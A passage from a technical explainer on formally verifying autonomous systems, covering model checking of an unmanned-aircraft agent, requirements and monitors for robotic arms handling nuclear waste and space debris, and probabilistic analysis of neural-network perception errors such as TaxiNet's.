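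The comparison is also a fairly easy test for the model, because the group built the model from the same encounter. Good agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the model is accurate when an intruder approaches from the side, climbs or changes speed. The group had also reduced the Executive to the plans it needs for avoiding other aircraft, so these results do not cover possible interference from the rest of its program.

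### More physics, fewer situations

A more realistic model can give a less reliable result, as Webster and colleagues explain. Suppose a sensor reports only whether an aircraft is approaching head-on. With a model that leaves out physics, AJPF can try both answers at every step, so it explores everything the agent might do in response. With a model that includes positions and speeds, the sensor gives an alert only if a simulated aircraft actually approaches head-on. If none does, AJPF never runs the agent's plans for avoiding a collision and misses any error in them.

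The first model therefore covers many situations but cannot express a rule about 500 feet, while the second can express the rule only for the encounters that somebody has built into it. The group recommends using several models with different amounts of physical detail. Engineers can also have AJPF vary the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, but adding just 100 speeds and 100 headings to the 1,001 sensor ranges would produce about ten million encounters.

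Engineers can combine the two checks by using the first to show that the agent always responds to an alert and the second to show that the response works. They still need to connect the two results, because the first check allows any delay before the agent responds, while the second assumes a particular delay.

### The fuel reading that stayed too long

The group had flown the Executive in the simulator before they checked it with AJPF. Most of the properties held, but some did not. One of the failures concerned fuel:

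    □ (B fuel(L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(L, N))

Here L is the fuel level and N is the number of the message that reported it. The property requires the Executive to delete every fuel reading eventually. If it keeps an old reading when a new one arrives, it believes the aircraft has two different amounts of fuel. It might then use the older, higher figure and approve a route the aircraft cannot complete.

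AJPF found a violation in 5 minutes and 41 seconds, after exploring 28 states. The group ran the check again with detailed output and found a state in which the aircraft was back at the ramp after landing, with a reading of 200 litres still among the Executive's beliefs. They first suspected the plans for approach and landing, but those deleted the reading correctly. The Executive received a fuel reading before taxiing out, before the approach and before taxiing in, and it had failed to delete the first one.

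The correction added one step to one plan. The repeated check found no errors. It took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds because AJPF had to explore all 365 states, whereas the first check could stop as soon as it found a violation.

The simulated flights had missed the error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel, so the Executive made the same decision whichever reading it used. To expose the error, a tester would have had to think of a flight on which the fuel was nearly exhausted at just the right moment. AJPF could detect it without such a flight because the property concerns the stored belief, whether or not that belief leads to a bad decision.

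However, someone had to think of the fuel property. Three other properties require the Executive to have a belief about its fuel before it taxis, cruises or starts its approach, and an out-of-date reading would satisfy all three. Even the fuel property allows the Executive to hold two readings for a while, as long as it eventually deletes both. A stricter property would forbid it from holding two different readings at once.

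The plans for avoiding an intruder may have had a similar fault. In the 2012 version, as printed, the agent adds the belief that it is in the avoidance phase but doesn't delete it after the danger has passed. If the full program worked the same way, the belief would remain after the first encounter, and the intruder formula would be true for every later intruder, whatever the agent did.

### From simulation towards approval

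Other researchers have since developed parts of this approach. Usach, Vila and Torens, in *Architectural Design of a Safe Mission Manager for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describe software that adapts a mission when something goes wrong, accepting worse performance to keep pursuing the mission's objectives. They separate monitoring events from choosing a response and from executing it, and they formally verified a policy for choosing responses. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) extends the idea of a checkable rulebook to road traffic. It expresses the rules as automata with clocks, which can represent deadlines, and proposes deriving the outline of a BDI agent's plans from these automata.

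Formal proof has come closest to operational use in the part of the problem that Webster's group left to trusted subsystems. NASA's DAIDALUS software predicts whether an unmanned aircraft will come too close to another and calculates which manoeuvres would keep them apart. Dutle (2024), in *Formal Methods in the Field Air*, describes how NASA researchers first helped to define "too close". They wanted a definition that would give the same result for both aircraft in an encounter and would not cause an alert to disappear and then return while both flew straight. They used the PVS theorem prover to check candidate definitions for these properties.

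They then proved results about the algorithms. For example, if NASA's Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS) marks a manoeuvre as free of conflict, the aircraft will meet no conflict along that path within the period DAIDALUS looks ahead. This result concerns positions and distances, like the 500-foot check and unlike most of AJPF's other results about the Executive. It has its own assumptions, including DAIDALUS's assumption, when predicting conflicts, that neither aircraft will manoeuvre.

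The proofs are also about a mathematical model, not the Java and C++ software that users run. *A provably correct floating-point implementation* (Bernardes Fernandes Ferreira, 2023) notes that the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. NASA's developers compare the software's numerical results with the verified model's, which is good evidence but is again a form of testing.

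Proof can also expose mistakes in a published standard. Aircraft broadcast their positions in a compressed form, and pilots and manufacturers had reported inaccuracies. Dutle's group analysed the method, found that software following the existing requirements could place an aircraft hundreds of miles from its true position, and corrected the requirements. An agent such as the Executive could not have detected this error from its own plans, because its decisions could be consistent with the false position.

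DAIDALUS is now the reference implementation in DO-365, the US standard for detect-and-avoid equipment. According to FLC's *Story Gallery*, a collection about technology from federal laboratories, the US Navy's aviation command has built DAIDALUS into a ground-based system and approved that system for use in military airspace. The Aviationist's *MQ-9B SeaGuardian Flies in U.S. Airspace Like Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reports that the Navy's system, Guardian, was still waiting for FAA approval in September 2025. The Navy has therefore approved a system containing formally verified algorithms, but DAIDALUS provides alerts and guidance about other traffic, whereas the Executive manages a whole flight.

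Civil aviation has accepted more automation without giving up the pilot. On 30 September 2026 the FAA approved Garmin Autoland, an emergency system that can land an aircraft by itself, for another turboprop, the Epic E1000 AX (Comoglio, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, 2026). The same month, an aircraft operated by Joby Aviation flew autonomously for 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). The UK's military regulator has certified the Protector, a large unmanned aircraft, for all classes of airspace, but a pilot flies it remotely (Unmanned Systems Technology, *WOLF Advanced Technology*, 2026).

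No published approval of a civil aircraft appears to rely on model checking of an agent's decisions. Webster and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and noted that AJPF would have to pass rigorous qualification before an authority such as the FAA could accept its results.

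## Robotic arms for nuclear waste and space debris

A robotic arm has to touch objects, often without knowing how heavy, slippery or fragile they are, whereas an unmanned aircraft stays safe largely by keeping its distance from them. Researchers have built decision-making software for robotic arms to sort waste from old nuclear buildings and to catch a spent rocket motor in orbit.

### Sorting old waste

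The UK has 4.9 million tonnes of legacy nuclear waste, according to CORDIS's *The robots are coming to clean up our nuclear sites*. Ideally, workers would sort waste where they find it, but safety measures and shortages of staff, time and space often prevent this (UK government Contracts Finder notice, 2024). Sorting by hand is hazardous, so operators put all mixed waste into the more dangerous categories, according to The Engineer's *Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to invest £9.5m in autonomous radioactive waste sorting project*. Much of it then takes up expensive storage that it may not need.

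In *Autonomous Nuclear Waste Management*, Aitken, Shaukat and colleagues describe the waste-handling task at the Box Encapsulation Plant, which Sellafield was then developing. A container arrives holding sealed canisters or a mixture of objects such as gloves, glass and hand tools. Its records may be incomplete. Someone has to identify each item, lift it onto a table and decide whether it needs treatment, such as cutting, drilling or crushing. The item then goes into an export container, which is packed to leave few empty spaces and no free liquid, since both can damage the container over time.

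At the plant's test rig in Workington, operators did this by steering large industrial arms remotely. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes more basic sorting elsewhere, in which workers in full protective equipment reach over thick walls using hand tools with grippers on the end.

### When stopping is not safe

A robotic arm can drop or crush an item, and either could release radioactive material. Dropped loads are a danger on nuclear sites with or without robots. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) reports that between April and September 2026, heavy lead shielding blocks fell about six metres and a steel crane rope fell near workers.

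Sorting errors are less visible. Putting low-level waste into a heavily shielded container wastes money, but putting highly radioactive waste into a lightly shielded one may endanger people for years before anyone notices. *A framework for capturing and representing the decision-making processes* points out that sorting is open to errors even without robots, because it relies on what individual operators know.

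An arm can also break down or jam inside a cell that nobody can enter. A wheeled inspection robot can usually just stop, and *Safe-ROS* (2025) gives such a robot a separate, verified function for stopping. An arm that stops while holding a canister above a table must keep gripping it, perhaps for days. If it stops halfway through a cut, it may leave the canister open. In orbit, debris that an arm releases may drift towards the spacecraft. Designers therefore have to define a safe state for each stage of the job, and at some stages the arm may be unable to reach one immediately.

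### A sorting agent without a proof

Researchers at Liverpool, Sheffield and Surrey built a laboratory system to automate this work, using the same kind of agent as in the satellites. Dennis, Aitken and colleagues (2016), in *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines*, explain how they divided the work in the first version, which sorted ordinary rubbish:

1. The vision system identifies the objects on a tray and publishes what and where they are.
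2. The abstraction engine removes the locations and tells the agent only what types of object are present.
3. The agent chooses a destination for each object, such as compost for plant matter or landfill for bricks.
4. The abstraction engine adds the locations back and passes the instructions to the arm's control software.
5. The arm moves the object while the agent waits for a report that it has finished.

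The team then extended the system to canisters. The arm lifts a canister into a V-shaped groove, simulates cutting it open with a laser pointer, and moves it to an export container. To find canisters, the vision system finds the flat table surface in the camera's depth data, groups the remaining points into objects, and fits a cylinder to each, which gives the canister's position, direction and radius.

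If the camera image after a cut differs from what the agent expects, the agent tries another tool. The team tested this by making a laser pointer fail. The test showed that the agent could replace a failed tool, but it did not show whether the agent could handle a real blade that jams halfway through a canister.

Aitken and colleagues describe the result as fully autonomous processing of canisters presented at random. They say the vision, agent and gripper control must all be adapted to other objects and materials before the system can handle a wider range of waste. The laboratory arm could lift only 7 kilograms.

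Nobody verified the agent in the nuclear project. In *A General Architecture for Flexible Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Cucco and Fisher explain that they were "not concerned with verification" and concentrated on letting the system reorganise itself after a fault. Developers have verified agents for other nuclear work. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), for example, describes an inspection robot whose developers checked its GWENDOLEN agent with AJPF.

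The sorting agent is also written in GWENDOLEN, so AJPF could check it too. One useful property would be

    □ (A_arm export(c) → B_arm cut_complete(c))

so that the agent never sends canister c for export unless it believes the cut is complete. Another would cover the arm's "done" reports. The agent deletes each report after reading it, so that it can't mistake an old report for news about the next object. If a programmer forgot one deletion, the agent might send a new command while the arm was still moving. This is the same kind of mistake as the old fuel reading that AJPF found in the aircraft agent.

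Such proofs would not show that the agent understands why something went wrong. Dennis, Cucco and Fisher give the example of an arm that fails to pick up an object. The arm may have moved to the wrong place, the gripper may not have closed properly, the software may have misidentified the object, or the camera may have located it incorrectly. Each fault needs a different remedy. After several failures, the agent concludes that the camera is probably at fault and switches to two less precise cameras. It then has to check whether its plans can still work with poorer images.

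### Catching a rocket motor

Spent rocket stages and other launch products make up about 18 per cent of the catalogued debris in orbit. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) checked software for catching one type of launch product, a small motor that satellites use to reach their final orbit. The software controls an arm on a spacecraft, which grips the motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. The software chooses where to grip by itself, although it contains no BDI agent.

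The software was almost finished when the team began to verify it. They first modelled the system in AADL, a notation for describing hardware and software components and the data that passes between them. A depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of points on the surfaces in its view. One component removes the background and stray points. The next divides the nozzle into smooth patches, calculates a possible grip for each and selects the best. A controller then moves the arm.

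The original program combined image cleaning and grip selection. After drawing the model, the team separated the two so that they could write requirements for each and monitor the data passed between them. In their 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues identify this modularity as central to assuring real robots.

### Twenty requirements in structured English

The team wrote two main requirements, that the spacecraft grasp the target at the best point and draw it closer, and that it not collide with the target. They expanded these into 20 requirements in all, and entered them in NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). FRET accepts a restricted form of English with up to six parts in a fixed order:

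    scope, condition, component, shall, timing, response

The component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. From each sentence FRET generates a temporal logic formula and a diagram of its meaning, so an engineer who cannot read the logic can still check it. For example, the rule against collisions is

    SV shall always satisfy !collide(SV, TGT)

where SV is the spacecraft, TGT is the target and the exclamation mark means "not".

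A precise sentence can still be the wrong one. Several of the published versions differ from the English beside them:

| Requirement in English | Version in FRET, simplified | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The software generates several possible grips | number of grips ≥ 0 | It is true even if there are none |
| The grip is at least 1 cm from the nozzle's edge | offset = 1 | It forbids 2 cm |
| The gripper touches the target at the best point, within a margin of error | contact point = best point + margin | It requires an error exactly as large as the margin |

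A more detailed version of the collision rule requires only that the spacecraft and target not have the same position, but two large objects can collide while their centres are far apart. In the experiments, the team instead monitored the distance from each joint of the arm to the gripping point. This is a better check, but it leaves out the parts of the arm between the joints.

FRET cannot detect these mistakes because each sentence is valid in itself. A reviewer could find them by testing the requirement with an example it should reject, such as an empty list of grips.

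### From a sentence to a monitor

The requirement numbered R1.8 says in English that the arm shall capture the target at the best grasp point. In FRET it became

    SVA shall satisfy captured(TGT) ⇒ contactpoint(SVA, TGT) = BGP

where SVA is the arm, BGP is the best grasp point and ⇒ means "if ... then". The team turned this into a formula about the past, because a monitor can only judge what has already happened:

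    ■ (grasp ⇒ near)

The symbol ■ means "at every moment so far". The FRET sentence has no timing word, so the formula makes the timing explicit. If the formula used "at some moment" instead, it would be true before the arm moved, since the arm has not yet grasped anything. The formula also replaces "equal to the best grasp point" with "near" it. This is sensible because no real gripper reaches an exact point, but someone then has to choose how close counts as near.

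The team used a tool called ROSMonitoring to build a monitor from the formula. It reads recorded events in order and keeps a running verdict:

| Current verdict | Event | New verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied so far | No grasp | Satisfied so far |
| Satisfied so far | Grasp | Violated so far |
| Satisfied so far | End of run | Satisfied |
| Violated so far | Gripper is near the point | Satisfied so far |
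| Violated so far | Gripper is not near, or end of run | Violated |

"Satisfied" and "violated" are final, while the other two verdicts can change as more events arrive.

An arm that never grasps anything would pass, although the English requirement is that it capture the target. The monitor also compares the gripper's position with the point the software chose, so an arm that gripped exactly at a badly chosen point could satisfy R1.8.

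### Proofs about choosing a grip

The team used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to check the choice of grip. A programmer states what must be true before and after each part of a program runs, and Dafny tries to prove that the code always meets those conditions. The team proved properties of the two components that clean the image and choose the grip, covering five of the 20 requirements.

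Dafny checked the team's hand translation of the robot's Python code, whereas AJPF checks the program that actually runs. The team also wrote simplified versions of library functions that Dafny lacks. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, as do the proofs about the aircraft software DAIDALUS.

One proof shows that the cleaned point cloud is never empty. The function that removes the background could have deleted every point, so the team made it return the original cloud unchanged in that case. This satisfies the requirement, but the next component may then search the background for a place to grip.

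The choice of grip has a similar weakness. Dafny proved that the software returns one of the grips it calculated, and that the selection function returns the grip with the best angle score. But if no grip meets the ideal score, the software returns the first on its list. It raises a warning only if it calculated no grips. A cautious designer might want a warning in both cases, so that the arm does not close on a poor grip without anyone knowing.

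### Limits that appeared on the hardware

The proofs do not cover physical contact, so the team also ran the system in a simulator and on a testbed with two real arms. One arm acted as the spacecraft's, and the other held the target and imitated how a weightless object moves when pushed. Monitors checked eight requirements. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which looks back on this and other projects, explains that the monitors were meant to bridge the gap between the models and reality.

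All the monitored requirements held in simulation, but two failed on the real arm:

- **Pulling distance.** The arm had to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 metres. The real arm's safety mode stopped it sooner, so the team lowered the minimum to 0.2 metres.
- **Gripping force.** The gripper had to apply 180 newtons. This was the most it could produce, and it did not always reach it. The team changed the requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons, based on experiments.

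With these changes, the testbed met the requirements. Changing a requirement to fit the hardware is reasonable if the new limit is still safe, and the original 180 newtons left no allowance for a gripper that fell slightly short. But an operator would want more than a laboratory test with a 3D-printed nozzle as evidence that 100 newtons can hold a real motor in orbit.

The paper gives the distances in metres in its list of requirements but in centimetres in its discussion. Metres fit the rest of the experiment, since a pull of 0.3 centimetres would hardly move the target. The FRET formula omits the units, so it would be the same in either case.

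The team then tested the monitors by reducing the gripping force to 40 newtons. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported a violation about 134 seconds after the arm first detected its grasp. The monitors recorded the low force immediately before the loss of the target. The experiment tested only one kind of fault, and because the team ran the monitors on log files afterwards, it does not show whether a live warning would have come early enough to save the grip.

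The team neither proved nor monitored three of the other requirements. They placed the camera at the required distance by hand and judged by eye whether the arm followed its path. The third requirement, that the target be motionless before contact, was met because the test used a stationary target. Most real debris tumbles, according to *Repeated Impact-Based Capture of a Spinning Object by a Dual-Arm Space Robot*, so a working mission would need to measure the motion and match or stop it.

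### Why touching is harder than avoiding

For the unmanned aircraft, the separation rule set only a minimum distance, since more distance was always safer. A gripper's force has to stay between two limits, because too little drops the object and too much crushes it. In the debris study, the upper limit was the gripper's maximum force. For a corroded canister, it depends on the strength of the metal, which may be unknown.

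The lower limit depends on friction. If a gripper presses on an object from both sides with force F, and the coefficient of friction is μ, it can resist a pull of up to

    2μF

before the object slips. Suppose μ is 0.3. A grip of 100 newtons can then resist a pull of 60 newtons. If a film of oil halves μ, the same grip can resist only 30. None of the 20 requirements mentions friction, so the gripper could meet the force requirement and still drop the target.

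Measuring the force is difficult too. The simulator had force sensors on the gripper's fingertips, but the real gripper estimated the force from its motor current. *Probabilistic approach to physical object disentangling* (2020) notes that radiation in nuclear cells can make accurate touch and vision sensors hard to use. It addresses tangled waste, where lifting one object may drag others along. Its method chooses movements using only the positions of the robot's joints, without a model of the objects.

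Factories avoid most of these problems by controlling what reaches the robot. Stolkin, who leads the Extreme Robotics Lab in Birmingham, told The Engineer that robots succeeded in manufacturing because factories are structured and precise, whereas nuclear waste is unstructured.

Actions can also fail halfway. The satellite proofs assumed that a request for a path would eventually succeed, and a satellite that misses its position can usually try again. But a failed grasp may change the problem, so the agent needs to know much more than that the grasp failed before it tries again. The canister may have cracked or rolled under another object. In orbit, a gripper that touches a floating motor without catching it will push it away or set it spinning, so the next attempt begins with a moving target, contrary to the requirement.

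A model checker can explore every response an agent could make to a list of possible failures. Engineers could model a grasp as ending in success, a miss, a slip or a crushed object, and check that the agent has a suitable plan for each. They would need physical tests to find out how often each outcome happens and whether the list is complete. It may also help to derive requirements from the hazards instead of writing them for software that already exists. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) does this for robots that help people dress, another task that depends on physical contact.

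### Arms at nuclear sites in 2025 and 2026

Most of the robotic work at Sellafield that developers have described publicly involves either fixed procedures or close human support. Engineering Matters' *Packing nuclear waste with robots* (2023) describes a demonstration in which industrial robots used lasers to cut up empty waste skips, so that the skips would take up less room in stores that must operate for at least a century. The technology is standard in other industries, and a robot needs little autonomy to cut up a familiar metal box. In August 2026 a robotics centre in West Cumbria opened an immersive environment where specialists can plan decommissioning work while still making the decisions themselves (World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026)).

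Autonomous sorting has been demonstrated with simulated radioactivity. *Making nuclear decommissioning safer with AI*, an account by Faculty, which developed the software, describes a robot called Dexter that identifies an object's type and material and chooses a drum for it. If Dexter cannot decide, a person finishes the task remotely, which is conditional autonomy on the scale described earlier. This handover helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty. If it mistakes one material for another with high confidence, it will put the object in the wrong drum without handing over to a person.

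According to CORDIS, an earlier European project, RoMaNS, claimed the first deployment of an autonomous, AI-controlled robot in a radioactive environment. In June 2025 the UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority announced funding for a larger step, routine sorting. It will provide up to £9.5 million over four years, so the project could run until 2029. The authority described the system, Auto-SAS, as the first to sort radioactive waste autonomously on a nuclear site. Sellafield is a partner, but the system will go to Oldbury, another former nuclear site. AtkinsRéalis and Createc will build it, using lessons from an earlier competition (AtkinsRéalis, *NDA group launches £9.5 million partnership to revolutionise nuclear waste management*, 2025).

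## When the agent's beliefs are wrong

A verified agent can follow its plans perfectly and still cause an accident if its beliefs are false. Engineers therefore need separate evidence about how often beliefs are false and what happens to the whole system when they are.

### From an echo to a belief

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used an underwater vehicle as a test case in its Assured Autonomy programme. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a low-cost BlueROV that uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable, without GPS and in currents that are only partly known.

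Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, present software for a simulated vehicle of this type. It makes decisions with a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of checks and actions, instead of BDI plans. But it still has to turn signals into statements such as "the pipe is lost", and an error can enter at each step:

1. **Signal.** Side-facing sonars record echoes from the seabed. A buried stretch of pipe may give no usable echo.
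2. **Classification.** A neural network marks which parts of the sonar image show pipe. It might mark a ridge of sand, or miss real pipe on a kind of seabed that was absent from its training data.
3. **Estimation.** The software calculates where the pipe is relative to the vehicle. An error in the vehicle's heading puts the pipe in the wrong place.
4. **Threshold.** The software declares the pipe lost after 120 seconds without a detection. The designers chose a long delay so that buried sections would not cause false alarms, but the vehicle may then search in the wrong place for two minutes.
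5. **Statement.** The program records only whether the pipe is lost. A pipe that went undetected for one second and a pipe that went undetected for 119 seconds produce the same belief.

The model of a pipe-following vehicle in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) shows how large an estimation error can be. Its sonar measures range at right angles to the vehicle's heading, so for a pipe at distance y, with an angle θ between the vehicle and the pipe, the range is

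    r = y / cos θ

If the vehicle is 10 metres from the pipe and at 30 degrees to it, the sonar range is 11.5 metres. A vehicle that wrongly believes it is parallel to the pipe would place the pipe 1.5 metres too far away, even though the sonar is working correctly.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a detector misses one hazard in 1,000, and that the agent using it always avoids a hazard it believes in. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters is

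    1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that never makes a wrong decision therefore has a 63 per cent chance of running into something. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a detector that misses no more than about one hazard in 100,000.

In practice, misses are often not independent. Suppose instead that the detector is perfect in clear air but misses half of all hazards in fog, and that one mission in 500 takes place entirely in fog. The overall miss rate is still one in 1,000. But if each mission has 1,000 encounters, the foggy mission has about 500 misses and the other 499 missions have none.

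This pattern can mislead testers. A campaign of 100 missions has an 82 per cent chance of meeting no fog. The testers would then have recorded 100,000 encounters without a miss. They could use the testing formula given earlier to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below one in 33,000, when it is actually one in 1,000. The formula is correct only when encounters are independent, which these are not.

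Looking twice also helps less when misses are correlated. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same hazard twice would be one in a million. In the fog example it is one in 2,000, because the second look takes place in the same fog. Radiation damage to a camera can be worse, because it does not clear. If dead pixels hide a hazard in one photograph, they will also hide it in another taken from the same position.

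### Attaching probabilities to percepts

AJPF tries every combination of percepts on its list, but it treats a common combination the same as one that occurs once in a million missions. Probabilistic model checkers take this difference into account. In PRISM, the best known in this field, engineers give each possible next step a probability, and the tool calculates how likely a property is to hold over all runs. The model is a Markov chain if probabilities determine every step, and a Markov decision process if some choices remain open. In the second case, PRISM calculates the lowest and highest values the property's probability could take, depending on those choices.

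Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, designed a simplified BDI agent whose program a tool can translate automatically into a PRISM model. The designer states a probability for each percept and for the feedback from each action, such as success or failure, along with how many reasoning cycles each usually takes to appear.

Their example is a boat that searches an area for mines. The percept "sea state is too high" has a probability of 0.5 and an average delay of 10 cycles. When the sea is too rough, the boat stops and waits for its operators, who tell it to continue with probability 0.6 or to abort with probability 0.4. The team then asked PRISM for

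    P_min=? [ F≤100 mission_complete ]

which is the lowest probability that the boat completes its mission within 100 steps. F means "eventually", like ◇, but here it has a limit. The limit counts steps of the model, not seconds, and the model uses two steps for each reasoning cycle.

The answer was about 0.64. In one version of the program, each event could trigger only one plan, which gave a Markov chain with 157,072 states and a probability of 0.6389. The other version left some choices open, such as whether to return to a missed area immediately or at the end of the mission. It had 270,268 states, and the worst choices gave 0.6357. PRISM took about 38 seconds to build each model and 2 seconds to compute the probability.

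The designer supplies these probabilities. Izzo and colleagues prove that the translation is possible if the probability distributions exist, but do not show how to measure them, and figures such as 0.5 and 0.6 appear to be illustrative. An error in these inputs carries through to the result, however precisely PRISM calculates it. If the detector in the earlier example misses one hazard in 500 instead of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one miss rises from 63 to 86 per cent.

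The team also proposes that the agent consult the model during a mission and choose the plan most likely to succeed. Wrong probabilities would then lead to worse decisions as well as misleading evidence.

### Proofs about a neural network

When a percept comes from a camera, its error rate depends largely on the neural network that interprets the images. Ideally, engineers would prove that the network is always right, but the proof would need a formula that picks out every image of, say, an aircraft left of a centre line, and nobody can write one.

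They can prove a more modest property, local robustness. Take an image x that the network labels correctly. The network is robust around x if every image x′ that differs from it by at most a small amount ε in each pixel value gets the same label:

    (|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i) → label(x′) = label(x)

One way to prove this is to calculate the range of values that each layer of the network can produce, starting from the whole range of permitted images. Another is to give the network's equations to a constraint solver, which searches for a counterexample. Farrell and colleagues report that an international competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools for such proofs on shared benchmarks.

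A successful proof covers more images than anyone could test, but all of them are close to x. Darkness or fog usually changes an image far more than ε allows. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, since a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust.

Watson, Alur and colleagues find in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) that network verification generally works only for networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model. In 2026 Farrell and colleagues still listed scale as a challenge, along with the narrow range of properties that tools can express. They also called for new languages to specify what a vision system should do.

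### Replacing a camera with its error rates

Another approach is to accept that the network makes mistakes, measure how often, and calculate the effect on the vehicle. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead.

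The team removed the camera and network from the model and put a table of error rates in their place. They obtained the rates by running TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the aircraft's true position. These are the results for heading:

| True heading | Network output: straight | Network output: left | Network output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
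| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They built a similar table for distance from the line and combined both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. PRISM could then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

Errors can accumulate over successive steps. Suppose an aircraft starts on the line, heading straight. The published rates imply a 27 per cent chance that TaxiNet mistakes this for heading left and the controller responds by turning right. Once the aircraft is heading right, there is about a 3.7 per cent chance that TaxiNet is wrong again and the controller makes a second right turn, taking the aircraft past the 35-degree limit. About one run in 100 therefore fails in this way within two steps, although the controller responds correctly to its information both times.

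The calculation does not depend on the network's size, and PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. But the error rates are only estimates. For example, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. By the testing formula, the true rate could still be as high as one in 700.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a tool that turns the number of images into a confidence interval for the final probability, but they left out the errors that never occurred in the data, and the tool could not complete more than four steps in two hours.

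They then added a run-time guard, which checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent on those images. The guard reduced the calculated probability of an accident.

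The calculated probability of aborting was very small, but it assumes that each image fails the check independently of the others. The published model sets the limit at 10 failures and gives each new image a 17.9 per cent chance of failing, so ten failures in a row occur about once in 30 million attempts. A dirty lens that makes one image fail would probably make the next nine fail too.

### Bright and dark taxiways

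The team's analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. Watson and colleagues examined the effect of lighting by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark sets. TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91.25 per cent in bright conditions and 53.87 per cent in dark ones.

The errors in the dark also mostly pointed the same way, so a controller could not average them out. When the aircraft was on the line and heading straight, the network estimated that it was angled to one side in 621 dark images and got it right in only 499. In bright conditions, the figures were 44 and 964.

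Watson and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line during two periods of 20 steps. They required it to start on the line and heading straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and reported the worst case:

| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
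| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled analysis treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next. Its result is ten times too pessimistic for a bright taxiway and far too optimistic for a dark one. Even 3 per cent is much too high for an airliner, so the example demonstrates the method rather than a system ready for use.

The team also derived a bound for when nobody knows in advance how the light will change. Suppose that the probability of failure in any single period, bright or dark, is at most ε. Then over k periods in any order it is at most

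    1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This bound resembles the formula for the imperfect detector, but it does not require every image to be independent, because ε already covers the worst of the listed conditions. To use the bound, engineers must also show that each period leaves the aircraft in a suitable state to start the next. The bound holds only for conditions that engineers have listed and collected images for, so if the list contains only bright and dark, the bound does not apply in snow.

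Other recent work replaces each error rate with a range. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate a guarantee that adapts when operating conditions differ from those in the original data. They obtain tight safety bounds for an artificial perception model and for a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill.

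*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses such ranges to build a shield, a component that restricts the agent to actions with a safety guarantee. The paper measures error rates separately for each true position, because a vehicle's behaviour can change its overall error rate. An aircraft that spends more time near the edge of the taxiway, for example, will make more of the errors common there. The separate rates remain valid when this happens, but a change in the light can still invalidate them.

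### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An error rate is useful only while the inputs resemble the data used to measure it, so engineers also try to detect when they no longer do. In the underwater vehicle, a monitor compares each sonar image with the network's training data. If the images become less similar to that data, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If they differ even more, it stops using the network to estimate the pipe's position until the images are similar enough again. This keeps the vehicle from forming new false beliefs, but it also leaves it without new information about the pipe.

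Stojcsics and colleagues tested a similar monitor on a second network, which detects faults in the vehicle's six thrusters. From the commands to the thrusters and their measured speeds, the network chooses one of 22 labels, such as "normal" or a particular loss of power in a particular thruster. The monitor works as follows:

1. For each label, it measures how poorly the new input fits the training examples with that label.
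2. It calculates what fraction of a separate set of known examples fitted their own labels at least as poorly. A low fraction means that the input would be unusual for that label.
3. The fraction for the network's chosen label is its credibility. One minus the highest fraction for any other label is its confidence.
4. It accepts the network's label if 0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence is greater than −0.1.

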